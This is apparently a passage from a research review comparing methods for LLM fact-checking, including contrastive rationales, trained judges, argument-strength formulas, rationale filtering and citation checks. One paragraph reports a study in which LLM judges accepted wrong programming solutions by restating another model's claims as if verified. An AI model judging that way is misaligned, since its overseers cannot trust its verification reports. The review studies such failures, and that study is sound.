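For the claim that Marlow Bay closed all its libraries, direct evidence would be the council's count of three closures. Logical reasoning would add that eight of the eleven branches must remain open. Semantic analysis might compare "all" in the claim with "three" in the report, and analysis of linguistic patterns might point to a contrast word such as "still". Asking the LLM for all four made its own guesses 1 to 4 points more accurate than letting it write freely. Leaving out logical reasoning made almost no difference on the hardest claims.

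The final step combines RoBERTa's two readings:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Here p₁ is the probability RoBERTa gives a verdict based on the rationale the LLM prefers, p₂ is the probability based on the other rationale, and the weights are learned and add up to 1. Suppose the LLM prefers the case for "true", but RoBERTa gives "true" a probability of only 0.4 based on that case and 0.2 based on the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.32, so the judge overrules the LLM.

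CRAVE's lead over the best alternative is much larger on claims that need three or four steps than on those that need two. With "gold" evidence, meaning the passages that the dataset's annotators marked as relevant, it was right on 77.9% of two-step HOVER claims, less than a point ahead. It was right on 75.9% of three-step claims, almost 10 points ahead, and on 72.9% of four-step claims, about 7 points ahead. When it had to find its own evidence for the four-step claims, it was right on 65.8%, still about 5 points ahead.

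### Worked examples instead of training

*Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents RAFTS, which first shows the LLM some solved cases instead of using a trained judge.

A keyword search finds 20 documents, and a trained retrieval model keeps the best five. The LLM uses these to write a short supporting argument and a short refuting argument, and is instructed to say when it has no relevant evidence. The system then finds up to ten labelled training claims that resemble the new one. The prompt lists each of these claims with its pair of arguments and its correct label, then ends with the new claim and its pair, with the label left blank. The LLM chooses the most probable label.

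Putting several solved claims about public services before the claim about Marlow Bay could show the LLM what the arguments for and against typically look like when a claim exaggerates a real cut. This would give the LLM some of what RoBERTa learns in training, without changing the LLM itself.

With GPT-3.5, RAFTS had an F1 of 57.3% on RAWFC, compared with 53.9% for the best alternative tested. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did nearly as well, at 56.6%. Yue and colleagues seem to calculate F1 from average precision and average recall, which gives a score at least as high as averaging the F1 scores for each verdict, so recall is a fairer way to compare RAFTS with L-Defense. Averaged across verdicts, RAFTS correctly identified 52.6% of claims, while L-Defense identified about 60% in its best run. The two also used different evidence, as RAFTS searched Wikipedia and L-Defense used the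 news reports in the dataset.

The main results compare RAFTS as a whole with other systems, so they don't show how much the opposing arguments contributed. Much of the gain could come from the solved examples or the better search.

### Sorting the evidence first

The highest score by far comes from *Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025). An LLM first labels each piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim, which is a test of entailment (whether one statement follows from another). The LLM then condenses the supporting evidence into one justification and the refuting evidence into another. If one side has no evidence, the LLM writes that justification from memory. Finally, the team trains a small model, RoBERTa or the similar XLNet, to predict the verdict from the claim and both justifications.

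With justifications from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 on RAWFC, compared with 0.61 for L-Defense, the best earlier system. On LIAR-RAW, XLNet scored 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier system. RoBERTa's score depended heavily on which LLM wrote the justifications. On RAWFC, it scored 0.83 with justifications from Mistral, 0.71 with Qwen's, 0.64 with Falcon's and 0.49 with Gemma's.

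It's a little surprising that the method works so well, because sorting evidence is hard for models of this kind. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Llama 3.1 recognised only 39% of contradicted scientific claims and Mistral only 27%, while Qwen3 recognised 80%. A specialised entailment model and the LLMs read the same five sentences for each claim but agreed on only 31% to 38% of verdicts. When they disagreed, the LLM was right about three quarters of the time. A sorting step based on such judgements would put many refuting sentences in the wrong group or leave them out.

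#### Does the label leak?

A jump from 0.61 to 0.88 on 200 test claims is so large that it raises the question of whether the classifier has some other access to the answer, which could happen in at least three ways.

The evidence itself could be biased towards Snopes's verdict. Kumar and colleagues used what they call the dataset's gold evidence, which may be only a selection, because some of their RAWFC claims have as few as four or five pieces, whereas Wang and colleagues count an average of 157 sentences per claim in the same test set. If the people who made the selection matched sentences against Snopes's finished article, they would have tended to keep those that supported its verdict. But that should also have helped the LLMs that Kumar and colleagues trained directly on the raw evidence, and the best of those reached only 0.66.

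Llama may also have memorized the claims. LIAR-RAW includes some claims with no evidence, so Llama wrote both justifications for these from memory. The classifier scored 0.48 on them, above the best earlier system's 0.42 on the whole dataset. Given only the claim, the classifier scored 0.24 on the whole dataset. Llama may well have trained on PolitiFact's articles, which would explain why its justifications could reflect the verdict. Yet when the team asked Llama for verdicts, with the evidence in the prompt, it scored 0.20. I find this the hardest result in the paper to explain. The claims without evidence may be few or unusual, but if they aren't, the justifications gave the classifier information about the verdicts that Llama couldn't provide when asked directly.

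Finally, the classifier could detect which group of evidence was empty or thin. A justification that amounts to "nothing here refutes the claim" is a strong hint that the claim is true, however well it is argued. A lack of refuting evidence is a reason to believe a claim, but using it this way isn't comparing two arguments.

The method did less well on some other datasets. On X-Fact, which has seven verdicts and claims in 25 languages, the best version scored 0.46, against 0.42 for the earlier baseline. On claims about the war in Ukraine, it scored 0.73, against 0.61. The team collected evidence for both datasets from web pages linked to the claims.

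Two checks would settle much of this: testing the system on claims that first appeared after Llama's training ended, and training a classifier on only the number of supporting and refuting pieces. If the counts alone gave a score near 0.8, the justifications would add very little.

### What happens without the trained judge

If rationales for the correct verdict were clearly stronger, an ordinary LLM should be able to read a pair of opposing rationales and pick the correct one. Three teams tested this by having an LLM decide. The last column of the table shows results for a trained judge that saw no rationales. This judge read the evidence in L-Defense and CRAVE, and only the claim in the system by Kumar and colleagues.

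| System and test (% macro-F1 or accuracy) | Trained judge, both rationales | LLM judge, both rationales | Trained judge, no rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Defense, RAWFC | 60.1 | 29.7 | 51.8 |
| CRAVE, two-step HOVER | 77.9 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| CRAVE, three-step HOVER | 75.9 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| CRAVE, four-step HOVER | 72.9 | 59.1 | 70.3 |
| CRAVE, FEVEROUS | 93.6 | 82.5 | 92.6 |
| Kumar and colleagues, RAWFC | 88 | 35 | 46 |

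The figures for CRAVE use gold evidence. The LLM judge was worse than the trained judge in every row, and worse than a trained judge that had no rationales in every row except two-step HOVER.

The L-Defense result is the most damaging for the idea that comparing the two cases reveals which claims are false. ChatGPT scored 44.4% from the claim alone, 39.3% from the claim and all the news reports, and 29.7% with the two rationales written by Llama 2. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Llama scored 0.54 with raw evidence and 0.35 with its own two justifications, while RoBERTa scored 0.88 with those same justifications. Being given a case for each side appears to have confused ChatGPT and Llama more than it helped them.

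One reason could be that a three-way verdict requires judging how much stronger the case for "true" must be before a claim counts as true and not half-true. RoBERTa can learn this from hundreds of examples, but ChatGPT had to guess. Its macro-F1 was well below both its average precision (39.3%) and its average recall (38.9%), which happens when a model greatly overuses some labels and hardly uses others. HOVER has only two verdicts, and the LLM did better there, at least on the simpler claims.

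LLM judges may also reach verdicts without really checking the claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines why judge models accepted wrong solutions to programming problems. In two of the pairings studied, judges took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of wrongful acceptances, most often by restating the other model's claims as if that verified them. Reviewers also attributed 30% to 75% of the weakest pairing's correct rejections to luck.

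But the gap may be too small to use. We can estimate how often the correct side would have the better rationale from ChatGPT's ratings of the L-Defense rationales, if we again guess a standard deviation of 1 point for the difference within a pair and assume a normal distribution. The correct side would have the sounder rationale for about 63% of false claims and 70% of true ones, and the more informative rationale for about 54% and 73%. A judge that rated the rationales exactly as ChatGPT did and chose the higher-rated side would therefore miss more than a third of false claims on either measure.

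#### Other cues for the classifier

RoBERTa evidently extracts more information from the texts than this. It may have learned to assess argument quality more accurately than ChatGPT does, or it may use other signals.

The claim's wording is one such signal. The classifier in the study by Kumar and colleagues scored 0.46 on RAWFC when given only the claim, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Perhaps false claims on Snopes tend to concern certain people or use certain phrases.

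Kumar and colleagues also looked at which words in the rationales the classifier gave the most weight. These included stock phrases such as "supported by multiple sources" and "credible evidence" for true claims, and "disputes the claim" and "outdated story" for false ones. Such phrases suggest that the LLM had already judged the evidence while writing, and that the classifier partly recovers that judgement. This can still give correct verdicts, but it depends on the rationales showing when the LLM's case is weak.

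A result from Zheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On four-step claims, a judge trained on rationales written from gold evidence was right 72.9% of the time with gold evidence, but only 57.1% of the time when CRAVE had to retrieve the evidence. A judge trained on rationales written from retrieved evidence was right 72.2% of the time with gold evidence and 65.8% with retrieved evidence. Both judges were given the same texts in the retrieved-evidence test, so the 9-point difference there comes from what each had learned in training. If the first judge had learned to recognize good arguments in general, its accuracy should have fallen less.

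The rationales sometimes improved accuracy only slightly. On four-step claims with gold evidence, CRAVE was only 2.6 points more accurate than a judge that read the evidence directly, and on FEVEROUS only 0.9. The gain was 7 to 8 points on two-step and three-step claims. When the system had to find its own evidence, the accuracy of the judge without rationales fell to between 46% and 53%, roughly chance. The judge, RoBERTa, can read only 512 tokens at once, so the retrieved pages may have been too long for it. If so, the LLM helped mainly by condensing them.

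### One side is often enough

Kumar and colleagues also trained their classifier with one justification missing, which shows how much the comparison itself adds.

| What the classifier read | RAWFC macro-F1 | LIAR-RAW macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both justifications | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Only the supporting one | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Only the refuting one | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.24 |

A single justification provides most of the benefit. On RAWFC, the supporting justification alone raises the score by 0.34, and adding the opposing one raises it by a further 0.08.

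The supporting side is also more useful. The difference on RAWFC is only 0.03, which could easily be chance with 200 claims. On LIAR-RAW it is 0.12 with 1,251 claims, which is much less likely to be chance. This agrees with the L-Defense ratings, in which the text arguing for a claim varied more with the claim's truth than the text arguing against it. Macro-F1 combines all the verdicts, so these figures can't show directly whether false claims are harder to recognise, but they suggest that false claims are recognisable mainly by the weakness of the case for them, and less by the strength of the case against them.

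Some further evidence comes from a version of CRAVE in which the judge apparently read only the rationale the LLM had preferred. This version scored within 1 point of the full system on every test and slightly higher on FEVEROUS. If this reading of Zheng and colleagues' brief description is right, the trained judge could decide almost as well without comparing rationales.

### Turning arguments into numbers

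The trained judges don't show how they reached a verdict, so a user who disagrees has nothing to correct. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) replaces the judge with a formula.

An LLM writes an argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, without any retrieved evidence. It then rates each from 0 to 1 for how accurate it is and how well it makes its point. The claim also has a starting score, *b*, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the LLM's own estimate that the claim is true. If *s* is the strength of the support and *a* the strength of the attack, the final score is:

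b + (1 − b)(s − a), when s is at least a

b − b(a − s), when a is greater than s

A final score above 0.5 means "true". The formula can also handle several arguments on one side, whose strengths v₁, v₂ and so on combine as 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

For example, the case against the false claim that Marlow Bay closed all its libraries is that only three of eleven branches closed. The case for it is that the council "confirms library closures", which is accurate but doesn't show that every library closed. The ratings here are invented.

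| Ratings | Start (b) | Support (s) | Attack (a) | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM sees that the defence is weak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 | False |
| The LLM overrates the defence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | True |
| The LLM overrates the defence but already doubts the claim | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | False |

One inflated rating is enough to reverse the verdict, even though the attack hasn't changed. Several mediocre arguments can also reverse it. For example, two defences rated 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is slightly above the attack's 0.8 and gives a final score of 0.52.

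In a real case the team describes, Mixtral rated a fallacious argument against a true claim at 0.9, and the system called the claim false. Lowering the rating to 0.5 produced the correct verdict. The team counts this as an advantage, because a user can see the faulty argument, change its rating and know that the score will never move in the wrong direction. However, the user has to recognise the fallacy.

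The ratings and arguments faithfully explain the final score, since the formula uses nothing else, but they don't explain why the LLM gave those ratings. An LLM that already treats a claim as true could give high ratings to any argument that supports it.

When the starting score is neutral, the verdict depends only on the comparison, so these results are a fairly clean test of it. Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and up to eight models. With one argument per side, comparison was less accurate than asking the model directly in 21 of 22 cases. The exception was Gemma 7B on one dataset, where comparison was one point more accurate. On medical exam claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time when the formula compared its two arguments. Using GPT-4o's own estimate as the starting score raised the accuracy of the comparison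 to 83%.

So the arguments left out, or the ratings distorted, much of GPT-4o's existing knowledge. Weaker models also have this problem, but a strong model has more knowledge that can be lost. Adding arguments for and against each argument didn't reliably help. With a neutral start, it raised GPT-4o's score only from 74% to 76%.

Comparing the arguments directly might avoid some of the trouble with ratings. *ART* (2026) also builds a tree of supporting and attacking arguments, and has a judge LLM read one from each side together and decide which is stronger or declare a tie. The judge could still find the defence of the library claim convincing and choose it, but it would have to read that defence next to the council's figures.

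### When the comparison fails

#### Half-true claims

Wang and colleagues expect the two sides to be about equally strong when a claim is half-true, and sometimes this works. One RAWFC claim blamed the Obama administration for the shortage of protective masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Snopes, neither the Obama nor the Trump administration refilled the stockpile after it ran down in 2009. L-Defense produced a reasonable case for each side and correctly answered "half".

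L-Defense wrongly labeled as false a claim that a Harvard study proved Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Snopes rated the claim half-true because some updates did slow phones with worn batteries, though Apple said the purpose was to prevent shutdowns. Neither of L-Defense's rationales mentioned batteries. The supporting rationale relied on Harvard's reputation and falling iPhone sales, and the refuting one cited a lack of support for the claim in its evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute most of L-Defense's errors on RAWFC to poor evidence of this kind.

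A tie is also ambiguous. It suggests that the claim is partly true if both cases are strong, but that nobody has enough evidence if both are weak. The formula used by Freedman and colleagues returns the starting score whether support and attack are both 0.9 or both 0.1. A judge therefore has to consider how strong each side is, as well as the difference between them.

Systems also differ in how they treat mixed claims. Suppose someone posts that Marlow Bay closed three libraries, which is true, and shortened the central library's hours, which is false. Under the judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, one refuted part refutes the whole claim. One prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) allows "refutes" only when every important part is refuted, so this claim would be labelled conflicting. The same two rationales should therefore lead to different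 verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* also reports that LLM judges under-use verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them.

#### One-sided retrieval

Wang and colleagues expect the comparison to become easier when a search finds evidence for only one side, because the other side's rationale will be visibly weak. This is right if the missing evidence doesn't exist, but if the search failed to find it, the same reasoning leads to a confident mistake. For example, without the council's report, the defence of the library claim could still quote the resident who lost a branch, while the refutation would have only the central library's opening hours.

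Searches often find only part of the evidence. On four-step HOVER claims, CRAVE found at least one relevant passage for 92% of claims, but only 59% of all the relevant passages. That 59% was higher than the alternatives managed, but CRAVE's accuracy was still 7 points lower than with the gold evidence. A claim that depends on four facts can look well supported when the search finds evidence on only the two that are right.

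Adding evidence doesn't always solve this. On LIAR-RAW, the system by Kumar and colleagues scored highest (0.61) when a claim had 6 to 20 pieces of evidence and lowest (0.43) when it had more than 50. On RAWFC, the score fell much less, from 0.94 for claims with 11 to 20 pieces to 0.87 for those with more than 50.

#### Equally fluent sides

All these systems benefit when the LLM is bad at defending the wrong side. The rationales were written by older models such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. These models often wrote that the evidence didn't support the verdict they had to defend, and a small classifier can easily learn to spot that.

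A newer model might argue both sides in the same confident tone, without conceding anything. A judge with the council's report could still check the library claim against the number of branches. But the trained judges in L-Defense, CRAVE and the system by Kumar and colleagues receive only the claim and the two rationales, so they can't make that check if neither rationale mentions the eleven branches.

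## Which checks and training methods make a rationale more reliable?

A fact-checking system can try to make a single rationale more reliable, instead of comparing two, by training the model that writes it on better examples or by checking the finished text against its evidence.

### Right labels on poor rationales

To train a small model to explain its verdicts, developers often have larger models write rationales for claims with known labels, then keep the rationales that end in the right verdict. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the L-Defense researchers, argue in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* that this filter is too coarse. A rationale in their data typically has more than ten steps, such as checking the source or the plausibility of a number, but the label is only "real" or "fake", so a model can easily pick the right one after several pointless or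 mistaken steps.

To find such steps, the team deleted each one in turn and measured how the probability of the verdict changed for a small model. If E is the whole rationale, the contribution of step *i* is

Δᵢ = log P(verdict | claim, E) − log P(verdict | claim, E without step *i*)

In rationales with the right verdict, 43% of the steps lowered the verdict's probability. The team calls rationales with many useless steps unnecessary and those with too few useful steps insufficient. Only about 13% of the rationales with the right verdict passed the team's sufficiency test when cut to their best four steps.

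Both figures probably understate the rationales' quality. Most contributions were close to zero, so many of the negative ones could be noise, and rationales with wrong verdicts had almost the same share of negative steps (42%). A good step can also seem unnecessary when another step supports the same verdict. If a refutation of the library claim cites both the eight surviving branches and the central library's Sunday hours, deleting either would hardly change the verdict. The sufficiency test is also stricter than it looks because, as printed, it multiplies the full rationale's log-probability by 0.99. Log-probabilities are negative, so the shortened text needs a higher one than the full rationale to pass.

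### How extra checks reject true claims

The same team describes over-verification, in which a model runs so many checks that one of them wrongly fails and the model calls the claim false. Suppose a model makes ten independent checks of a true claim, each check wrongly fails 5% of the time, and a single failure is enough for a verdict of "false". The model then rejects the true claim with probability

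1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A single check that wrongly fails 5% of the time would reject only 5% of true claims. If a claim had to pass ten checks, each could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of the time to keep the share of true claims rejected at 5%.

The extra checks do catch a few more false claims. Suppose one check targets the actual error and finds it 80% of the time, while nine irrelevant checks each wrongly fail a claim 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the model rejects 1 − 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 87%, of false claims. The additional 7 percentage points are right verdicts with wrong rationales. Real checks aren't independent, and if they tend to fail together, the model rejects fewer true claims than it would with independent checks.

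Wang, Miao and colleagues blame over-verification for the poor results of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. We can work out its recall, the share of each kind of item it labelled correctly, from the accuracy and F1 scores they report. If a model makes *M* mistakes in total and gets *T* items of one kind right, then F1 = 2T/(2T + M), so

T = M × F1 / (2(1 − F1))

On PolitiFact++, gpt-oss-120b made about 124 mistakes and had an F1 of 0.572 for fake items. These figures imply that it correctly labeled about 83 of the 97 fake items (85%) as fake. The table shows the same calculation for three models on all four test sets.

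| Test set | gpt-oss-120b, fake | gpt-oss-120b, real | Qwen3-235B, fake | Qwen3-235B, real | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fake | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 85% | 31% | 69% | 61% | 40% | 91% |
| PolitiFact++ | 85% | 44% | 80% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| MultiDis | 94% | 59% | 95% | 86% | 79% | 87% |
| EUDisinfo | 70% | 61% | 83% | 72% | 48% | 84% |

Qwen3-235B, which isn't a reasoning model, recognised more real items than gpt-oss-120b on every test set. On MultiDis and EUDisinfo, it also detected at least as many fakes.

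But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is also a reasoning model, and it leaned towards "real" on all four sets, so the team's conclusion that reasoning models "always" over-verify is too strong. The prompt also matters. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on MultiDis rose from 68% to 85% when a different prompt had it first identify the persuasion techniques in an item. None of these models had evidence to consult, so they often just checked whether something sounded odd. *LLMpedia* counts only an explicit contradiction as refutation. This rule would prevent many such failures, since a figure that only seems high would not be grounds for rejecting a claim.

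### Choosing rationales by their steps

The team's remedy, LonsRex, starts with 316,000 labelled claims. Three Qwen models each write a rationale for every claim, and the researchers discard wrong verdicts and garbled or cut-off texts. They then give each remaining rationale two scores:

1. The first rises with the average contribution of the steps and falls with the share of steps that contribute negatively. It also falls if the best three steps would do better alone, because the others are then padding.
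2. The second compares the rationales for the same claim. A program groups similar steps into perspectives, such as source checking, and rates each perspective by how much its removal changes the probability of the verdict.

The researchers average the scores, keep 200,000 rationales and train models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on them. The largest model gives the correct verdict on 68% of GossipCop++, 87% of PolitiFact++, 92% of MultiDis and 85% of EUDisinfo. It scores 4 to 10 percentage points higher than when trained on all 598,000 rationales with correct verdicts, and 3 to 5 points higher than when trained on a similar number written by Qwen3-32B alone.

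It's less clear why the filter works. The second score is supposed to favour rationales that cover many useful perspectives, but in the printed formula every perspective adds a negative number, so covering more lowers the total. The filter may therefore work largely by picking short rationales. Training on the shortest rationale that reaches the right verdict for each claim would test this, but the team doesn't report trying it.

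The gain also comes with a trade-off, because LonsRex made the model much more likely to label items as real. On GossipCop++, the 4-billion-parameter model originally recognised 31% of real items and 84% of fake ones when it reasoned step by step. After training, it recognised 76% of the real items but only 60% of the fake ones (again calculated from accuracy and F1).

Rationales by gpt-oss-120b that reached the right verdict made especially poor training material. A small model trained on them was right on only 57% of PolitiFact++, compared with 83% for one trained on Qwen3-32B's. The team thinks the small model learned to over-verify. Keeping only rationales with the right verdict could also be responsible, because a model that calls too many claims fake is right more often on fake ones. If its recall were 85% on fake claims and 44% on true ones, with equal numbers of each, 0.85/(0.85 +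 0.44), or about two thirds, of the remaining examples would be labelled "fake". The small model could have learned that imbalance without learning anything about checking.

LonsRex is designed to remove padding, but it does not test whether each step is true. In one of the team's examples, gpt-oss-120b classified a news article about coral bleaching as fake, partly because a figure of 99.7% seemed extreme and "very very severe" sounded informal. The trained model correctly classified the article as real, using about two thirds as many tokens, but its rationale wrongly matched the quotes to statements from a bleaching event in 2016–2017. The article gives 2017 as the date of an earlier record, so it must be about a later event.

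### A model that explains what the document doesn't support

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a document and a statement, explains whether the document supports the statement, and gives a verdict. Someone checking a rationale could run the model on each sentence.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote explanations for 52,000 training examples. An example was kept only if its label was correct and its explanation raised the probability that the model being trained gave the correct label. The example also had to help that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases when included in the prompt as a demonstration. About 28,000 examples passed and were used to train the model.

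The model then went through reinforcement learning, earning one point each for the right verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led a "novice" model to the right verdict. The novice, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, received the document, the statement and the explanation.

In principle, the reward for explanations should also improve what Zhu and colleagues call error verifiability. Suppose FaithLens wrongly decides that the council report supports the library claim. A persuasive explanation would lead the novice to the same mistake and earn nothing, but an explanation that left the mistake visible would earn the point. Whether the reward has this effect in practice is unknown, because Si, Wang and colleagues rated explanations only where the verdict was right.

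Across 12 tasks, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for Llama 3.1 8B before training. Checking 1,200 statements cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The reward for explanations mainly improved the explanations themselves, since removing it lowered macro-F1 by only 0.7 but lowered GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100. Human raters found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of 120 comparisons and less informative in 12%, though they preferred GPT-4o's slightly more often for readability.

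The main results don't separate supported statements from unsupported ones. "Unsupported" covers both statements that the document contradicts and those it never addresses, so a true sentence about Marlow Bay would count as unsupported if the document didn't mention it.

### Checking each sentence against its source

A sentence-level check splits the rationale into sentences, finds the passage each one cites, and has a person or a model judge whether the passage supports the sentence. A program can handle the parts that need no judgement, such as confirming that a quotation appears in the source. Oracle-rephrase is similar to the sentence-level check, but relies on a stronger model's judgement instead of a cited source.

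A genuine quotation may still not fully support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quote from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but a judge model found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

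Most of Claude's shortfall came from quoting too little. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A failed check therefore often means the citation is incomplete, and treating every failure as a fabrication would be another form of over-verification.

Checkers also make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of the text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker and two of the commercial models it uses on 29,320 statements. Each model alone accepted about 89% of supported statements and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If errors were independent, a five-sentence rationale in which every sentence is supported would pass without a false alarm about 56% of the time (0.89⁵). Each model would still miss about a third of unsupported sentences.

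GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. On a sample of about 3,000 statements, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported statements than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Its overall score was about the same (80.0 against 79.6). The rule mostly reduces false alarms while missing more unsupported statements, which may be worthwhile if false alarms lead people to ignore the checker.

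#### What passes every check

A check that only looks up cited passages would pass the statements about the council's report and the resident in the wrong-side rationale about Marlow Bay. It can't find facts the writer didn't cite, such as the total number of branches.

Omissions like this are common. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts marked which retrieved passages were relevant to each question. GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages, and Llama 3.1 8B cited 27.4%.

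Marking the supporting evidence may not help readers notice what is missing. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *eTracer*, asked 30 people to find statements that the source documents contradicted. Participants found 27.9% of the contradictions with plain links to the documents, 23.4% when the system highlighted supporting sentences, and 51.9% when it highlighted contradicting sentences too. The difference between 27.9% and 23.4% could be due to chance. Writers had planted nearly all the contradictions in the dataset, so natural ones may be harder to detect. Still, for the library claim, highlighting contradicting evidence would put "three of the town's eleven" next to the sentence it undermines.

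Checking citations can miss bad inferences, because a conclusion such as "The town has therefore closed its libraries" may have no citation to check. *RW-Post* (2026) deals with this by having people separately score invalid reasoning, misused evidence, and whether the verdict is well supported. A text could use its evidence correctly but still reason badly and fail to support its verdict.

A passed check also doesn't show that the cited evidence produced the verdict. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested this by hiding parts of a model's input. For Qwen2.5-Omni's answers about documents, hiding the parts identified by the paper's tracing method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the parts the model had cited. The result varied between models, and for one model's answers about video, hiding the cited parts had the larger effect.

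#### Building the check into training

Developers can also reward a model for passing such checks. *EvidenceRL* (2026) notes that a model rewarded only for its whole answer can be right while relying on unsupported reasoning, so it rewards each claim's consistency with the evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) is stricter and gives credit for a correct medical answer only if every statement reaches a minimum grounding score. An average would be too lenient, since nine statements scoring 1 and one invented statement scoring 0 still average 0.9.

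Training for faithfulness requires a different reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes the input to see which factors affect the model's decision, then rewards explanations that mention a factor only if it had an effect. This could reveal when a model rejects the library claim because of the word "all", but it wouldn't make the explanation better grounded.

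### From debating the text to fixing the verdict in code

Early attempts to correct rationales had several models discuss them. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), where "faithful" means grounded, GPT-3.5 first explained a verdict on a political claim. Two debater models, only one of which had a list of error types, then looked for errors and read each other's feedback. When a judge model decided that they agreed, or they ran out of rounds, another model rewrote the explanation.

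Human raters found 6 of the 20 debated explanations free of errors, compared with 4 of the 20 originals. The drop in total errors, from 25 to 17, is a little more encouraging, whereas explanations revised by a single model working alone had 32. GPT-4 Turbo gave every method nearly 5 out of 5, and its scores hardly correlated with the human ratings (0.15 at best). The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it gave early evidence that a judge model may measure groundedness poorly.

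A November 2026 study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gives the models much less freedom. Its "Tribunal" works as follows:

1. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim, with quotes.
2. A program checks that each quote appears in the evidence.
3. An auditor reads the quotes without knowing who proposed them or which side they were meant to support.
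4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor independently reads it the same way, then derives the verdict from the admitted findings by a fixed rule. If it admits none, the Tribunal abstains.
5. A model writes the explanation.

With LLaDA, a mistake in the prose overturned a good verdict. That can't happen here because the last model can't change the verdict or add a citation.

The researchers compared the Tribunal with simpler methods on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Every method received the same passages, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages collected for other claims. The table shows the number of correct verdicts for Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The last column also includes 90 claims with too little or conflicting evidence.

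| Method | Supported claims (105) | Refuted claims (105) | All claims (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 72 | 74 | 186 |
| One 27B judge | 44 | 73 | 156 |
| Majority of five 9B readings | 74 | 83 | 196 |
| 9B Tribunal | 69 | 61 | 164 |
| 27B Tribunal | 50 | 71 | 156 |

The larger judge did worse almost entirely on supported claims. It often answered "not enough information" for these claims, but rarely called them false. For example, one true claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names, so the 27B judge answered "not enough information". Strictness mostly hurt true claims, as over-verification did. The researchers had developed the prompts with the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so this isn't good evidence that larger models are worse fact-checkers in general.

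The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims, but it did better as a second opinion. When its verdict replaced the 9B judge's on the claims where it reached one, the number of correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195. The 95% interval for that gain just touches zero. Five readings gave about the same total and used a similar amount of compute. Across versions of the Tribunal, 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct, and replacement made 4 to 5 of every 100 of the judge's correct verdicts wrong.

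Checking quotes in code guarantees only that they exist. When the researchers removed the real evidence, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. For example, it returned a verdict of "refuted" on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The fixed rules could also be too rigid. Three passages put tourism at 8% to 11% of Kenya's GDP, which plainly refutes a claim of 24%, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the version the researchers describe, a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a time period.

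Models from different companies may not provide an independent check either. The 27B Qwen judge and a judge from Google's Gemma family were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. This matters for rules like GauntletScore's. If two models each wrongly reject 5% of statements, both wrongly reject the same statement 0.25% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when their errors are identical.

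### The methods side by side

The gains below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Information it needs | Measured gain | Separate results for true and false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LonsRex filter (Wang, Miao and colleagues) | Padding and over-verification | Labelled claims and several rationales for each | 4 to 10 points of accuracy over keeping all right-verdict rationales | Yes, as F1 |
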